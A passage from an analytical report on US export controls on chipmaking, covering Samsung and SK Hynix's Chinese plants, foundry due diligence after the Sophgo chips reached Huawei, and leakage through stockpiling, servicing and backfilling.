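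Samsung and SK Hynix probably still use American machines, since they would otherwise have little reason to consult Washington so closely, but some of the equipment may come from elsewhere. A Japanese or Dutch machine outside US jurisdiction needs only its own government's permission, and both companies have been testing Chinese tools as a precaution, according to the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026).

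The most likely explanation is that BIS has treated at least some conversions of existing lines as part of keeping a fab in operation. A NAND plant that stays at 128 layers while competitors pass 200 soon makes chips that few customers want, so after a few years it is hard to separate operating a plant from upgrading it. BIS has not said publicly that it reads its policy this way. At the end of October 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, was still telling SK Hynix that Washington did not want more American tools going to China for upgrades or expansion.

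### The empty cleanroom in Dalian

Kessler's remark concerned a request that BIS could not easily call routine. SK Hynix wants to fill unused space in Dalian, called "Mod B", with American machines, according to *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향* (이, 2026). Solidigm would use the extra revenue to help pay for two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, which would cost about $45 billion and perhaps $100 billion over time.

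In late August 2026 Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Kessler and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. A person familiar with the meeting told Reuters that the officials seemed excited about a new American factory. Solidigm's executives then met Commerce officials nearly ten times in just over two months and redrafted the licence applications several times. They also needed the Treasury to waive its restrictions on American investment in China, but the Treasury said it would wait to see what the Commerce Department did.

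SK Hynix argued that it was only putting equipment in an existing cleanroom, not building a new facility. The subsidy rules draw a similar distinction, counting growth if it comes from additional space. The argument is weaker under BIS's policy, which makes no exception for existing space. Adding machines to an empty cleanroom increases the number of wafers a plant can process. The Commerce Department neither approved nor formally denied the application.

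On 4 December 2026, two people told Reuters that Solidigm had dropped the New York plants, and a third said Washington had still not granted the Dalian licences (*SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say*, The Korea Times, 2026). A spokesperson for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment.

The licences were probably not the only cause. One of the sources also blamed a weaker NAND market. TrendForce had found that prices fell for all types of NAND in November, and it expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. SK Hynix had also lost a possible source of money in October, when it suspended plans to list Solidigm on an American stock exchange. A company might well have reconsidered a $45 billion factory under those conditions even with its licences. Solidigm says only that it is exploring locations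 around the world and has not made a decision.

SK Hynix needs a separate licence to keep the existing production lines in Dalian supplied in 2027. It was negotiating that licence in early November, and Nam describes the talks on next year's permits as still under way. By 4 December none of the three companies had announced a licence for 2027. News of the 2026 licences came only in the last days of 2025, so the lack of an announcement is not yet a sign of refusal. But plants making a large part of the world's memory may again enter the final weeks of the year without knowing what they can import in January.

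### What South Korea has asked for and given

The South Korean government has argued on the plants' behalf since 2022. In October 2023 the president's office in Seoul announced the expanded VEU status and said the companies' most important trade problem was solved. In July 2025 South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States as part of a tariff agreement, and on 25 August President Lee Jae-myung met Donald Trump in Washington. Four days later, less than two years after the expansion, BIS announced the end of VEU status.

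South Korea's industry ministry responded by promising more talks to limit the damage. By September US officials had suggested yearly approvals to their Korean counterparts, roughly what the companies received in December. Korean diplomacy may therefore have helped keep the plants supplied, although BIS had already said it would license their continued operation. South Korea did not recover the open-ended status and has not obtained permission to expand Dalian, even with the offer of an American factory.

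South Korea has matched few of the US controls on China. It applies the common Wassenaar lists, and Korean law classes advanced memory processes as national core technology, so a Korean company must get government approval, or at least notify the government, before moving them abroad. That law mainly protects Korean industry from foreign competitors and does not substitute for controls on chipmaking tools like those of Japan and the Netherlands.

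The plants give Seoul more reason to fear Chinese retaliation, which CSIS suspected was behind this reluctance. If Seoul adopted matching controls, it would share responsibility for restricting fabs owned by South Korean companies, and Chinese law now allows penalties for companies that cooperate with some foreign controls. But without such controls, Seoul has no licensing decisions to bargain with. It cannot take over the licensing of American machines bound for Xi'an, as the Dutch government did with older immersion machines.

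Its interests in the MATCH Act, the American bill on allied toolmakers, are also mixed. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reports that the bill could make it harder for Samsung and SK Hynix to upgrade or expand in China, depending largely on its exceptions. But it could also slow their Chinese competitors, which would help the two companies keep their lead.

### Loophole or price of cooperation

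BIS mostly defended the revocation as fairness to American companies. This is not very persuasive, because few American fabs in China could have used the same privilege. Intel had sold its NAND plant there to SK Hynix, and no American company makes advanced memory wafers in the country. The argument is stronger for American toolmakers, but VEU status helped them by letting Lam Research and Applied Materials sell to the Korean plants without applying for licences.

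A better argument against the exemptions is security. They let companies put advanced machines in China and train local engineers to run them. In a serious crisis the Chinese government could seize the plants, and BIS could then cut off parts but not get the machines back. Every upgrade adds to this risk, by an amount that depends on what Chinese companies can already do. YMTC mostly makes chips with 160 and 232 layers and has started small-scale production at 294, so keeping Dalian at 192 layers doesn't deny China any NAND technology it lacks, though it does limit the number of Western machines in the country.

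Supporters of the exemptions reply that Washington needs these companies. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the HBM in American AI systems, and the United States wants both to build more factories in the country. James Jungbok Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that American policy puts heavy commercial burdens on the companies whose investment and cooperation it requires. John Lee (2026), in *SK Hynix’s China plans pose test for US semiconductor investment goals*, sees the same conflict in the Dalian application. The end of the New York project illustrates their point, though the weak NAND market makes it a less clear example.

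They can also point to market share. The research firm Omdia found that YMTC had 38.5% of the Chinese NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% in 2025, while Samsung fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix from 20% to 17%. 凤凰网 links the Korean losses to regulations that have made it harder to convert their plants since 2022. But the two companies together lost 5.5 points while YMTC gained 10.5, so nearly half of YMTC's gain came from other suppliers. The annual licences had been in force for only six months, and for most of the time before that, VEU status had let the Korean companies import what they wanted. Controls may have made the Korean companies hesitate to invest, but YMTC's progress probably mattered more.

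Yearly renewal gives Washington a regular chance to ask for something in return, but how much leverage this provides depends on whether BIS could accept the consequences of refusing. If it let Samsung's licence lapse, the Xi'an plant would gradually run short of parts, and customers in the United States would be among those paying more for memory. BIS could close TSMC's Nanjing plant with little harm to anyone outside it, but TSMC would not give up much to save 2.4% of its revenue. BIS can more credibly withhold machines for expansion, as it did at SK Hynix's Dalian plant. It kept to its policy there, and SK Hynix dropped the factory it had offered in exchange, so neither side got what it was bargaining for.

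Samsung and SK Hynix are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, even as their access to Western tools becomes less predictable (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). They may be responding to the demand for memory earlier in the year. But if they expect next year's licence to be tighter or withheld, they also have a reason to buy early and use each year's allowance in full. The plants will then modernise faster than they would have under a permission with no end date.

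## Due diligence: what TSMC and Samsung must know about their customers

TSMC and Samsung buy controlled machines for their plants in China, but as foundries they also sell to Chinese companies, and they can obey a ban only if they know who is buying. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, but four years later researchers found a TSMC chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors. Since 2024 BIS has twice changed the due diligence it expects of foundries, meaning the checks they make on their products and customers before a sale. The first change concentrated on the chip, and the second, for Chinese customers, on who owns the company that designed it.

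### What a foundry can see

A chip designer sends the foundry a file describing the pattern for each layer of the chip. The foundry makes the wafers and often sends them to a separate company, chosen by the customer, for packaging and testing. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, how large each chip is and whose name is on the contract, but it may never learn what product the chip ends up in or who buys that product. TSMC has warned investors that its position in the supply chain limits what it can find out about end products and their buyers.

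To comply with the main US controls, a foundry has to know who is behind an order and what the chip can do. The Entity List restricts supplies to particular organisations, and the controls on AI chips depend on performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that foundries often can't tell what a chip can do. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. If someone else does the packaging, a customer can order a modest-looking chip and later have it built into a much more powerful product.

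In October 2023, BIS put 13 Chinese organisations involved in developing AI chips on the Entity List. It also told foundries to treat any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, whatever the customer said about it. A foundry that sees this sign has to investigate, and if doubts remain it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence. Foundries had little reason to question a customer that was not on any list and whose chips had fewer than 50 billion transistors, but BIS later concluded that such chips could also exceed its performance limits.

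### The Sophgo chips

Sophgo was a customer of this kind. It is a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, and it was not on the Entity List in 2024. That October, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip. TSMC informed the US government. It had also stopped shipments to a customer whose design matched the chip, and Reuters identified the customer as Sophgo. Sophgo said that it had obeyed the law, had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and had given TSMC a report to prove it.

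People outside TSMC made the discovery after the chips had left the company. CSIS put the number of chips at more than 2 million in early 2025. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that nearly 3 million chips matching the Sophgo design had probably reached Huawei. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two such chips, so the estimates correspond to between 1 and 1.5 million processors, before losses in packaging. TSMC has not published its own estimate.

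In November 2024 the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter requiring a licence to ship AI chips made at 7 nm or below to China, and TSMC told the affected customers that it was suspending shipments. BIS, the department's export control bureau, can impose a requirement on one company by letter without publishing a rule. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that the US investigation of TSMC could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more. The Commerce Department had not then announced any charge or settlement, and TSMC said it obeyed the law and was cooperating. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would imply sales of at least $500 million, or about $170 per chip for 3 million chips.

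How much TSMC is to blame depends on which rule one applies. Under the Huawei rule of 2020, BIS would have to show that TSMC knew, or had reason to know, that Huawei was involved, which is what a front company exists to hide. The October 2022 rules are harder on TSMC because they require a licence to send a sufficiently powerful AI chip to any customer in China. If the Sophgo chip exceeded the limits, TSMC needed a licence even if Sophgo had been truthful about itself. Heim similarly told Reuters that TSMC should not have made an AI chip for a company based in China, particularly given the risk that it would end up with Huawei. TSMC's best defence is that it could not easily measure the performance of someone else's design, as BIS itself wrote three months after the discovery.

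### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS responded with a rule published on 16 January 2025 and required companies to comply from 31 January. Until then, a foundry could generally ship a chip unless something about the order suggested it was controlled. Under the new rule, it must assume an advanced chip is controlled unless it has specific grounds to decide otherwise. The rule sets out a procedure for foundries and packagers.

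1. **Check the manufacturing process.** The rule covers logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, if they are made at 16/14 nm or below or have non-planar transistors, the raised type used in most newer chips. The foundry knows this without asking anyone.
2. **Presume that the chip is controlled.** The foundry must treat it as an AI chip for data centres that exceeds the US performance limits.
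3. **Look for grounds to overcome the presumption.** There are three, based on who designed the chip, on a transistor count by the foundry, and on the same count by a trusted packager.
4. **If none applies, follow the AI chip controls.** For a Chinese customer, that means getting a US licence before shipping.

Under the designer route, a foundry may rely on what a designer approved by BIS reports about its chips' performance. The route began with a list of 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Approval does not exempt powerful chips from the controls, so Nvidia still needs a licence to send its best processors to China.

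BIS also created a class of "authorised" designers for companies it had not yet vetted. These designers must be headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries, most of which belong to the export control regimes, and must not have a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They give the foundry information about themselves, and the foundry passes it to BIS every quarter with the names and quantities of the chips it sold them. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire on each designer, which covers, for instance, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

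This second class was meant to be temporary. From April 2026, a company would have counted as authorised only if it had applied for full approval, and then for no more than 180 days. In a rule issued that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed this change to 31 December 2026.

The other two routes depend on how many transistors are in the finished package. If the foundry does the packaging itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, it can overcome the presumption by confirming that the total is below 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. If an approved packager does the work, it can confirm the total instead. BIS named 24 approved packagers, including TSMC, Samsung and the large Taiwanese packager ASE.

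This count doesn't require opening the design file, because the rule multiplies the chip's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If that number is 90 million, a 300 mm² chip counts as 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit, and a 400 mm² chip counts as 36 billion, which is over it. Two of the smaller chips in one package count as 54 billion, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a large processor into pieces and having an approved packager reassemble them.

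Chinese designers could use only the two routes based on transistor counts. BIS barred companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China from both lists, reasoning that they might face heavy pressure to give foundries false information. The count would probably have stopped the Sophgo order, because a chip meant for Huawei's competitor to the Nvidia A100 would probably have needed more than 30 billion transistors. The A100, an AI processor that TSMC makes on a 7 nm process, has 54 billion. If Sophgo had taken the wafers to an unapproved packager, TSMC could not have overcome the presumption at all.

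But a limit on each package does not restrict how many packages a customer buys. A Chinese company could still order a 27-billion-transistor AI chip at 7 nm, have an approved packager confirm the transistor count and then link hundreds of the chips in a data centre. The rule allowed this, although it would be less efficient than using larger processors.

### Taiwan's list of 2025

Until June 2025, TSMC's restrictions on Huawei rested on American law. That month Taiwan's trade administration added Huawei, SMIC and a number of their subsidiaries to its own list of restricted buyers, among 601 organisations from several countries. Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to send these organisations controlled high-technology goods. The United States had listed Huawei six years before Taiwan did, and SMIC four and a half years before. Japan, by contrast, had avoided publicly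 naming the Chinese chip companies it was restricting when it wrote its equipment controls.

The list changed little for TSMC. It probably mattered more for the smaller Taiwanese companies that sell materials, equipment and construction services for fabs, since they are less exposed to American penalties and some of their products contain no American technology. It also gave Taiwan its own law to enforce against companies that knowingly supplied Huawei.

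It would not have exposed Sophgo, though. A list of names works if the buyer gives its real name, and Taiwanese officials would have had to find Sophgo's connection to Huawei before they could list the company.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mostly concerns foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also narrows the ways foundries and packagers can overcome the presumption. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final" rule, meaning it applies immediately but BIS can still revise it, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

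The change affects designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, a place for which AI chips need a US licence. These places include China and other countries of concern, and the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will be passed on. For these designers, a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager no longer overcomes the presumption (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Only the designer route remains, and Chinese-owned companies cannot use it.

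| Designer | Ways to overcome the presumption before 19 November 2026 | Ways since then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved company, such as Nvidia or MediaTek | Approved status, or a transistor count | The same |
| Taiwanese start-up with no Chinese parent | Authorised status with quarterly reports, or a transistor count | The same |
| Singaporean company with no Chinese parent | A transistor count, or approval if BIS grants it | Approval only |
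| Company in China, or a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere | A transistor count | None |

On 18 November, TSMC could ship a 16 nm phone chip with 10 billion transistors, designed by a company in Shanghai, without a licence if an approved packager confirmed the transistor count. From 19 November, TSMC had to presume that the same chip was a data-centre processor, even if the packager confirmed the count. The change would not have affected the chip if a Taiwanese company had designed it.

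According to the Korean account, the purpose was to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips with transistor counts just below the limit from Korean and Taiwanese foundries. BIS described its aim more generally, as giving the US government oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced fabs elsewhere. BIS also changed its view of what a foundry should verify. In January 2025 it had argued that controls work better if they depend on technical facts such as the process and the number of transistors. For Chinese designers, the controls now depend on ownership and location, and BIS considers the remaining technical questions in a licence application.

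### What TSMC and Samsung stopped

TSMC called a halt to affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips do not need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC will also look more closely at where a customer operates, who its parent and main shareholders are, which packager it uses and how the chips will travel. These checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules "as applicable".

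Samsung also told Chinese customers that it would hold some shipments until they had US licences. The Financial Times named two of them, Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to 박 (2026), *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. The pause does not cover everything Samsung makes for them, and its size is unconfirmed. Samsung's foundry has a much smaller market share than TSMC's, so it may find it harder to replace customers of that size.

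The effects reach well beyond AI. Chips for phones, televisions and cars also use the 16 and 14 nm processes, which are more than a decade old (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license phone chips, but that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production.

### Whether the pauses went beyond the rule

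Once a Chinese designer could no longer use the transistor count to overcome the presumption, TSMC had to stop shipping that designer's 16 nm chips or find an exception. A separate 30-day allowance covered some shipments already on their way, but not new production.

TSMC's conditions on older processes are harder to explain by the rule alone. The presumption doesn't apply to ordinary 28 nm chips, so it gives TSMC no reason to refuse one for using advanced packaging, but other controls might. The United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and a 28 nm chip that exceeds the performance limits needs a licence like any other. TSMC may have decided that a customer asking for such memory and packaging is probably building an AI processor, and that refusing is safer than working out the chip's performance. That would be stricter than the presumption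 requires, but sensible for a company that has already faced a possible billion-dollar penalty for missing something.

TSMC also suspended shipments to several chip developers outside China while it reviewed its compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026). The rule required this for customers with a Chinese parent and may have required it for some in the five added countries. For any others, the pause was a precaution. Foundries had only three days between the rule's release and its effective date to establish who ultimately owned every customer. ASML's instruction to its American staff in October 2022 was also too broad, for a similar reason. Companies usually narrow such precautions as their lawyers finish reviewing the rules.

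BIS expects foundries to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in China, even though the transistor-count routes close only if a customer's ultimate parent is in one of the affected countries. A Japanese designer with a Chinese investor holding 20%, for example, could normally still use those routes. Another reason to collect this information now is a September 2025 rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) suspends that rule only until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, a foundry that doesn't know its customers' shareholders could break the rule without realising it.

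TSMC's conduct before 19 November is better evidence of its attitude. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until that day, although Reuters could not verify on what terms. If that is right, TSMC kept making AI chips for Chinese companies for two years after the Sophgo discovery, as long as the orders complied with the rules. It also supplied Huawei until the last permitted day in 2020. The pauses are therefore mostly compliance, with some extra caution where the rule was unclear, and are weak evidence of whether TSMC agrees with the policy.

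### Obeying a rule and achieving its purpose

A foundry can fully obey a rule and still have its chips reach the buyer the rule was meant to exclude. If TSMC had no reason to suspect Sophgo, it complied with the ban on Huawei, yet Huawei still obtained 2 to 3 million chips. Compliance figures would not have revealed a problem, because TSMC had no Huawei orders to report, and the failure became visible only when someone opened a finished processor.

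The November rule, by contrast, risks being too broad. It stops phone and television chips that nobody in Washington has described as a threat, because foundries cannot reliably distinguish them from AI chips and BIS no longer trusts the transistor count as a test. BIS can correct this by licensing harmless chips quickly. If it is slow, TSMC and Samsung will lose ordinary business, and Chinese designers will have more reason to move to Chinese foundries, even for products the controls were never meant to affect.

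The rule also depends on the foundries knowing who owns their customers. A foundry can measure a chip in its own laboratory, but to establish ownership it relies on company registers, the customer's answers and what its investigators can find. A Chinese group that controls a Taiwanese or Japanese designer through a nominee, someone who holds the shares on its behalf, could present the designer as an authorised company and use the designer route, which has no transistor limit. The foundry would report the sales to BIS every quarter, so officials would at least have a record to examine. TSMC missed Sophgo's connection to Huawei even though it knew Sophgo was Chinese, and a well-hidden Chinese owner of a company in a friendly country would be harder to find.

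## Leakage: stockpiling, repairs and replacement sales

Huawei apparently obtained TSMC's chips through another customer that hid the real buyer. Chinese chipmakers have bought far more equipment openly, because the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted fewer sales than the United States did, or restricted them later. Legal supply of this kind, which weakens a control without breaking it, is called leakage here. It takes three main forms:

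- **Stockpiling** is buying more than a company needs at the moment because it expects a restriction.
- **Repairs** include the spare parts, software and engineers' work that keep a machine running after its sale.
- **Backfilling** replaces sales that another supplier can no longer make.

### Sales to China since 2021

| Year | ASML's sales to China | Share of ASML's total | Tokyo Electron's sales to China, year from April | Share of Tokyo Electron's total |
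|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €2.7 billion | 15% | ¥0.5–0.6 trillion | Over a quarter |
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% | ¥0.5–0.6 trillion | About a quarter |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% | ¥0.8 trillion | 44% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% | About ¥1.0 trillion | About 42% |
| 2025 | €9.5 billion | 29% | Falling | About 32% in October–December |
| 2026 | – | About 20% (forecast) | – | – |

The ASML figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the accounts in ASML (2025). The company records each sale under the country where the customer's factory is, so its Chinese sales include machines for plants that Korean and Taiwanese companies own in China. Newspapers often report a higher share for China because they count only machine sales, not services. TrendForce, for instance, puts China at 33% of ASML's machine sales in 2025.

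ASML's Chinese sales rose by 250% between 2022 and 2024, according to the data site Voronoi, although the Dutch government tightened its controls twice in that time. Those sales have been slow to fall since. In July 2025 ASML expected China to provide around 25% of that year's revenue, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026), but the actual share was well above that. In October 2026 ASML expected a share of about 20% for the year, Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Even at the bottom of ASML's January forecast range for total sales, that share would be €6.8 billion, more than twice its Chinese sales in 2022.

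Tokyo Electron's share has fallen too. Combined sales in China by Tokyo Electron and two smaller Japanese toolmakers, Screen and Kokusai Electric, fell by nearly 20% in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce.

### What the delay of 2022–23 was worth

The US equipment rules took effect on 7 October 2022. Japan's took effect 289 days after the US rules, on 23 July 2023, and the Dutch rules 329 days after them, on 1 September. Until their own governments' rules took effect, Tokyo Electron and ASML could still ship machines that were later restricted, even after the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023.

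Tokyo Electron's gap covers 176 days of one financial year and 113 days of the next. At each year's average daily rate, the company sold about ¥0.5 trillion (about $3.7 billion) of goods and services to China in that time.

The same method gives €5.5 billion for ASML, but this is too high because its Chinese sales came late in the gap. China took 8% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2023, 24% in the second, 46% in the third and 39% in the fourth. Adjusting for this timing, ASML sold China about €4 billion of machines in the eleven months to the end of August, before the Dutch rule took effect. It sold about another €3 billion in the four months to the end of December, while it still had permission to ship its newer immersion machines.

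ASML and Tokyo Electron together sold China roughly $8 billion of equipment during the official gaps. Most of it was equipment that neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government later restricted, so the figure greatly overstates the sales that the delay made possible.

A narrower estimate is that China bought about two dozen of ASML's newer immersion machines in 2023, worth around €2 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China took 45% of ASML's immersion machines in 2023 and 70% in 2024. ASML sold 125 and 129 in those years, so about 56 went to China in 2023 and 90 in 2024. The committee also reports that Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between the two years, while orders for the two newest models fell to zero. If nearly all of the 90 machines were 1980is, China bought slightly more than 30 of that model in 2023, and the rest of that year's 56 would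 have been newer machines.

Two dozen machines are a small part of ASML's output but could matter a lot to Chinese chipmakers. If each exposes 4,000 wafers a day and an advanced chip needs 50 immersion exposures, 24 machines could process about 58,000 advanced wafers a month, provided the fabs had enough of everything else. That would be enough for many millions of AI processors a year. The committee cites estimates that Huawei produced between 200,000 and 800,000 AI processors in 2025, so either the machines mostly make other chips or something else is limiting production, such as low yields or a shortage of HBM.

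There is no similar breakdown for Tokyo Electron, but China's share of its sales rose from about 39% in the quarter before Japan's rule took effect to about 47% in early 2024. If Chinese customers had mainly been rushing to buy the 23 newly controlled items, the share should have fallen once METI began requiring licences.

These figures don't show what Chinese fabs would have bought without the threat of controls, or which fabs received the machines. Companies may also record a sale some time after shipping the machine. The delays led the committee's leaders to warn the Japanese and Dutch governments in October 2024 that joint controls would lose their effect if each update took a year or more.

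Chinese customers may also have bought early, ahead of the next round of American controls. On its earnings call for January–March 2025, Tokyo Electron said China's share had fallen by 8.4 percentage points to 34.3%, partly because it had brought some shipments forward into the previous quarter (AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* has the transcript). BIS issued its December 2024 rule in that previous quarter. But Tokyo Electron also said that investment by newer Chinese customers had peaked, and it did not link the early shipments to the rule.

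### The rush for HBM

The clearest case of stockpiling involves Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and smaller Chinese companies had been stockpiling it since early that year because they expected American restrictions. One of its sources said China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. BIS announced the restrictions on 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply, so buyers could order during several months of press reports and for four weeks after the announcement.

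Samsung was free to make these sales because older HBM needed no licence for most Chinese customers. It also had a good commercial reason to make them, since SK Hynix led the market for the newest HBM, which Nvidia was buying, while Chinese customers wanted the older kind.

The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a forecast that Huawei would make 800,000 Ascend 910C processors in 2025, thanks to stockpiled HBM, and around 300,000 in 2026 if HBM remained the bottleneck. Each processor uses eight HBM stacks, so the difference amounts to 4 million stacks, which gives some idea of how much the stockpile added. The US government's estimate for 2025 was much lower, at no more than 200,000 Ascend processors of all kinds. If that is right, either Huawei's stockpile was smaller than the forecast assumed or Huawei could not use it that quickly.

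Stockpiled HBM delays the effect of a ban only until the stock runs out, but a lithography machine bought before the ban can work for decades with maintenance.

### What an installed machine needs

The light source in an immersion machine fires about 6,000 laser pulses a second, or up to half a billion a day, and its parts wear out with use. ASML charges by the pulse for some light-source maintenance. Its accounts also list contracts for engineers' labour, moving machines between sites, and spare parts, including lenses and mirrors. Customers license some of its software for a fixed period, with support included.

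The machines need regular calibration as much as they need spare parts. Engineers measure how far each machine's patterns have drifted and correct the error. Multipatterning tolerates very little misalignment, so a fab with poor support would lose its most advanced production first.

ASML does not publish annual figures for the number of its machines in China. In late 2023 the head of its Chinese business, Shen Bo, put the total at nearly 1,400, including measuring machines. The committee's percentages imply that about 545 lithography machines went to China between 2022 and 2024, about 167 of them immersion machines.

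ASML does not publish its service revenue from China, but subtracting machine sales from total sales in China gives an estimate of about €1.4 billion for 2025, up from about €0.9 billion in 2023. These figures include upgrades as well as repairs. Worldwide, ASML's revenue from services and upgrades grew by 26.2% in 2025. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* attributes this mainly to the larger number of machines in use, heavier use by some customers and more EUV upgrades.

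### Who may repair what

Unlike American engineers, Dutch and Japanese engineers face no general ban on working in advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government decides on licences for controlled parts and technology but does not publish its decisions, so it is unclear how much support ASML is currently allowed to give the most advanced Chinese fabs. However, the government has backed away from the limits it discussed with the Biden administration.

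In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied several times for US licences to send goods to its repair subsidiaries in China and to SwaySure and SiEn, two fabs that the committee links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw. ASML could still supply most things from the Netherlands, so the fabs may still have had support. The committee concluded that ASML was trying to use its American subsidiaries to meet these customers' full maintenance needs. ASML also has a repair centre in Beijing, which it was reportedly expanding in 2025.

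A fab that cannot buy another immersion machine can still use the ones it has, but it cannot easily get a replacement for a worn lens from anyone except ASML, which depends on the German company Zeiss for its optics. The MATCH Act would restrict this kind of support as well as sales.

The committee wants much tighter limits but would allow exceptions where servicing protects a controlled machine. ASML engineers who visit a fab can also see whether a machine is still where the customer said it would be. If ASML withdrew them, it would lose that information, and Chinese engineers would have more reason to take the machines apart and learn to maintain them.

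### How quickly output would fall

Nobody has published a reliable measurement of how long an advanced fab can run without its suppliers, and two Chinese cases had different outcomes. Fujian Jinhua, a new DRAM maker, was still preparing for mass production when BIS put it on the Entity List in October 2018. American engineers left, and the company halted its preparations within months. YMTC already had working production lines when it lost its American engineers in October 2022. It kept producing and has since begun making more advanced chips.

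The difference suggests that a fab needs suppliers most when it is installing machines and starting production. YMTC lost its American suppliers but kept its Dutch and Japanese ones, so this does not show what would happen if ASML left.

The damage from a sudden ban on repairs would depend heavily on local repair skills. If, for example, 1% of a fab's lithography machines break down each month in ways that local engineers cannot fix, 89% will still work after a year, compared with 54% if the monthly rate is 5%. The fab could take spare parts from broken machines, so the decline might start slowly and then speed up as those parts ran out. Chinese fabs have had years of warning in which to store parts and train engineers, so a ban would probably do less damage now than in 2022.

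### Micron's lost customers

The best-known dispute over backfilling began at the end of March 2023, when China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, the American memory maker. In April, just before President Yoon Suk Yeol's state visit to Washington, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked the South Korean government to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to make up the shortfall if China banned Micron's chips.

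On 21 May China told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron. The next day a South Korean vice trade minister, Jang Young-jin, said the companies would make their own decision. Micron later said about half of its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk. Those customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, so it could lose about an eighth of its total revenue.

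No American rule prevented Samsung or SK Hynix from taking these orders, and neither company publicly promised to refuse them. Both had plenty of chips to offer in mid-2023, when they held large unsold stocks and were cutting production. It is hard to tell from their sales whether they took the orders. Samsung's sales to China rose by about half in 2024, but memory prices also recovered strongly that year, and its figures do not show which customers had previously bought from Micron.

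Washington could have punished the companies by refusing to extend the exemptions for their Chinese plants. Instead, it expanded them in October 2023, which suggests that US officials had not seen enough backfilling to justify a dispute or did not want one. Micron did not recover its position. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China.

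Washington wanted two Korean companies to give up legal sales to protect an American competitor from Chinese pressure. The request is a useful test of alignment because it had no legal force. The South Korean government declined to tell the companies to comply. They may have held back privately, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### The House committee's study of toolmakers

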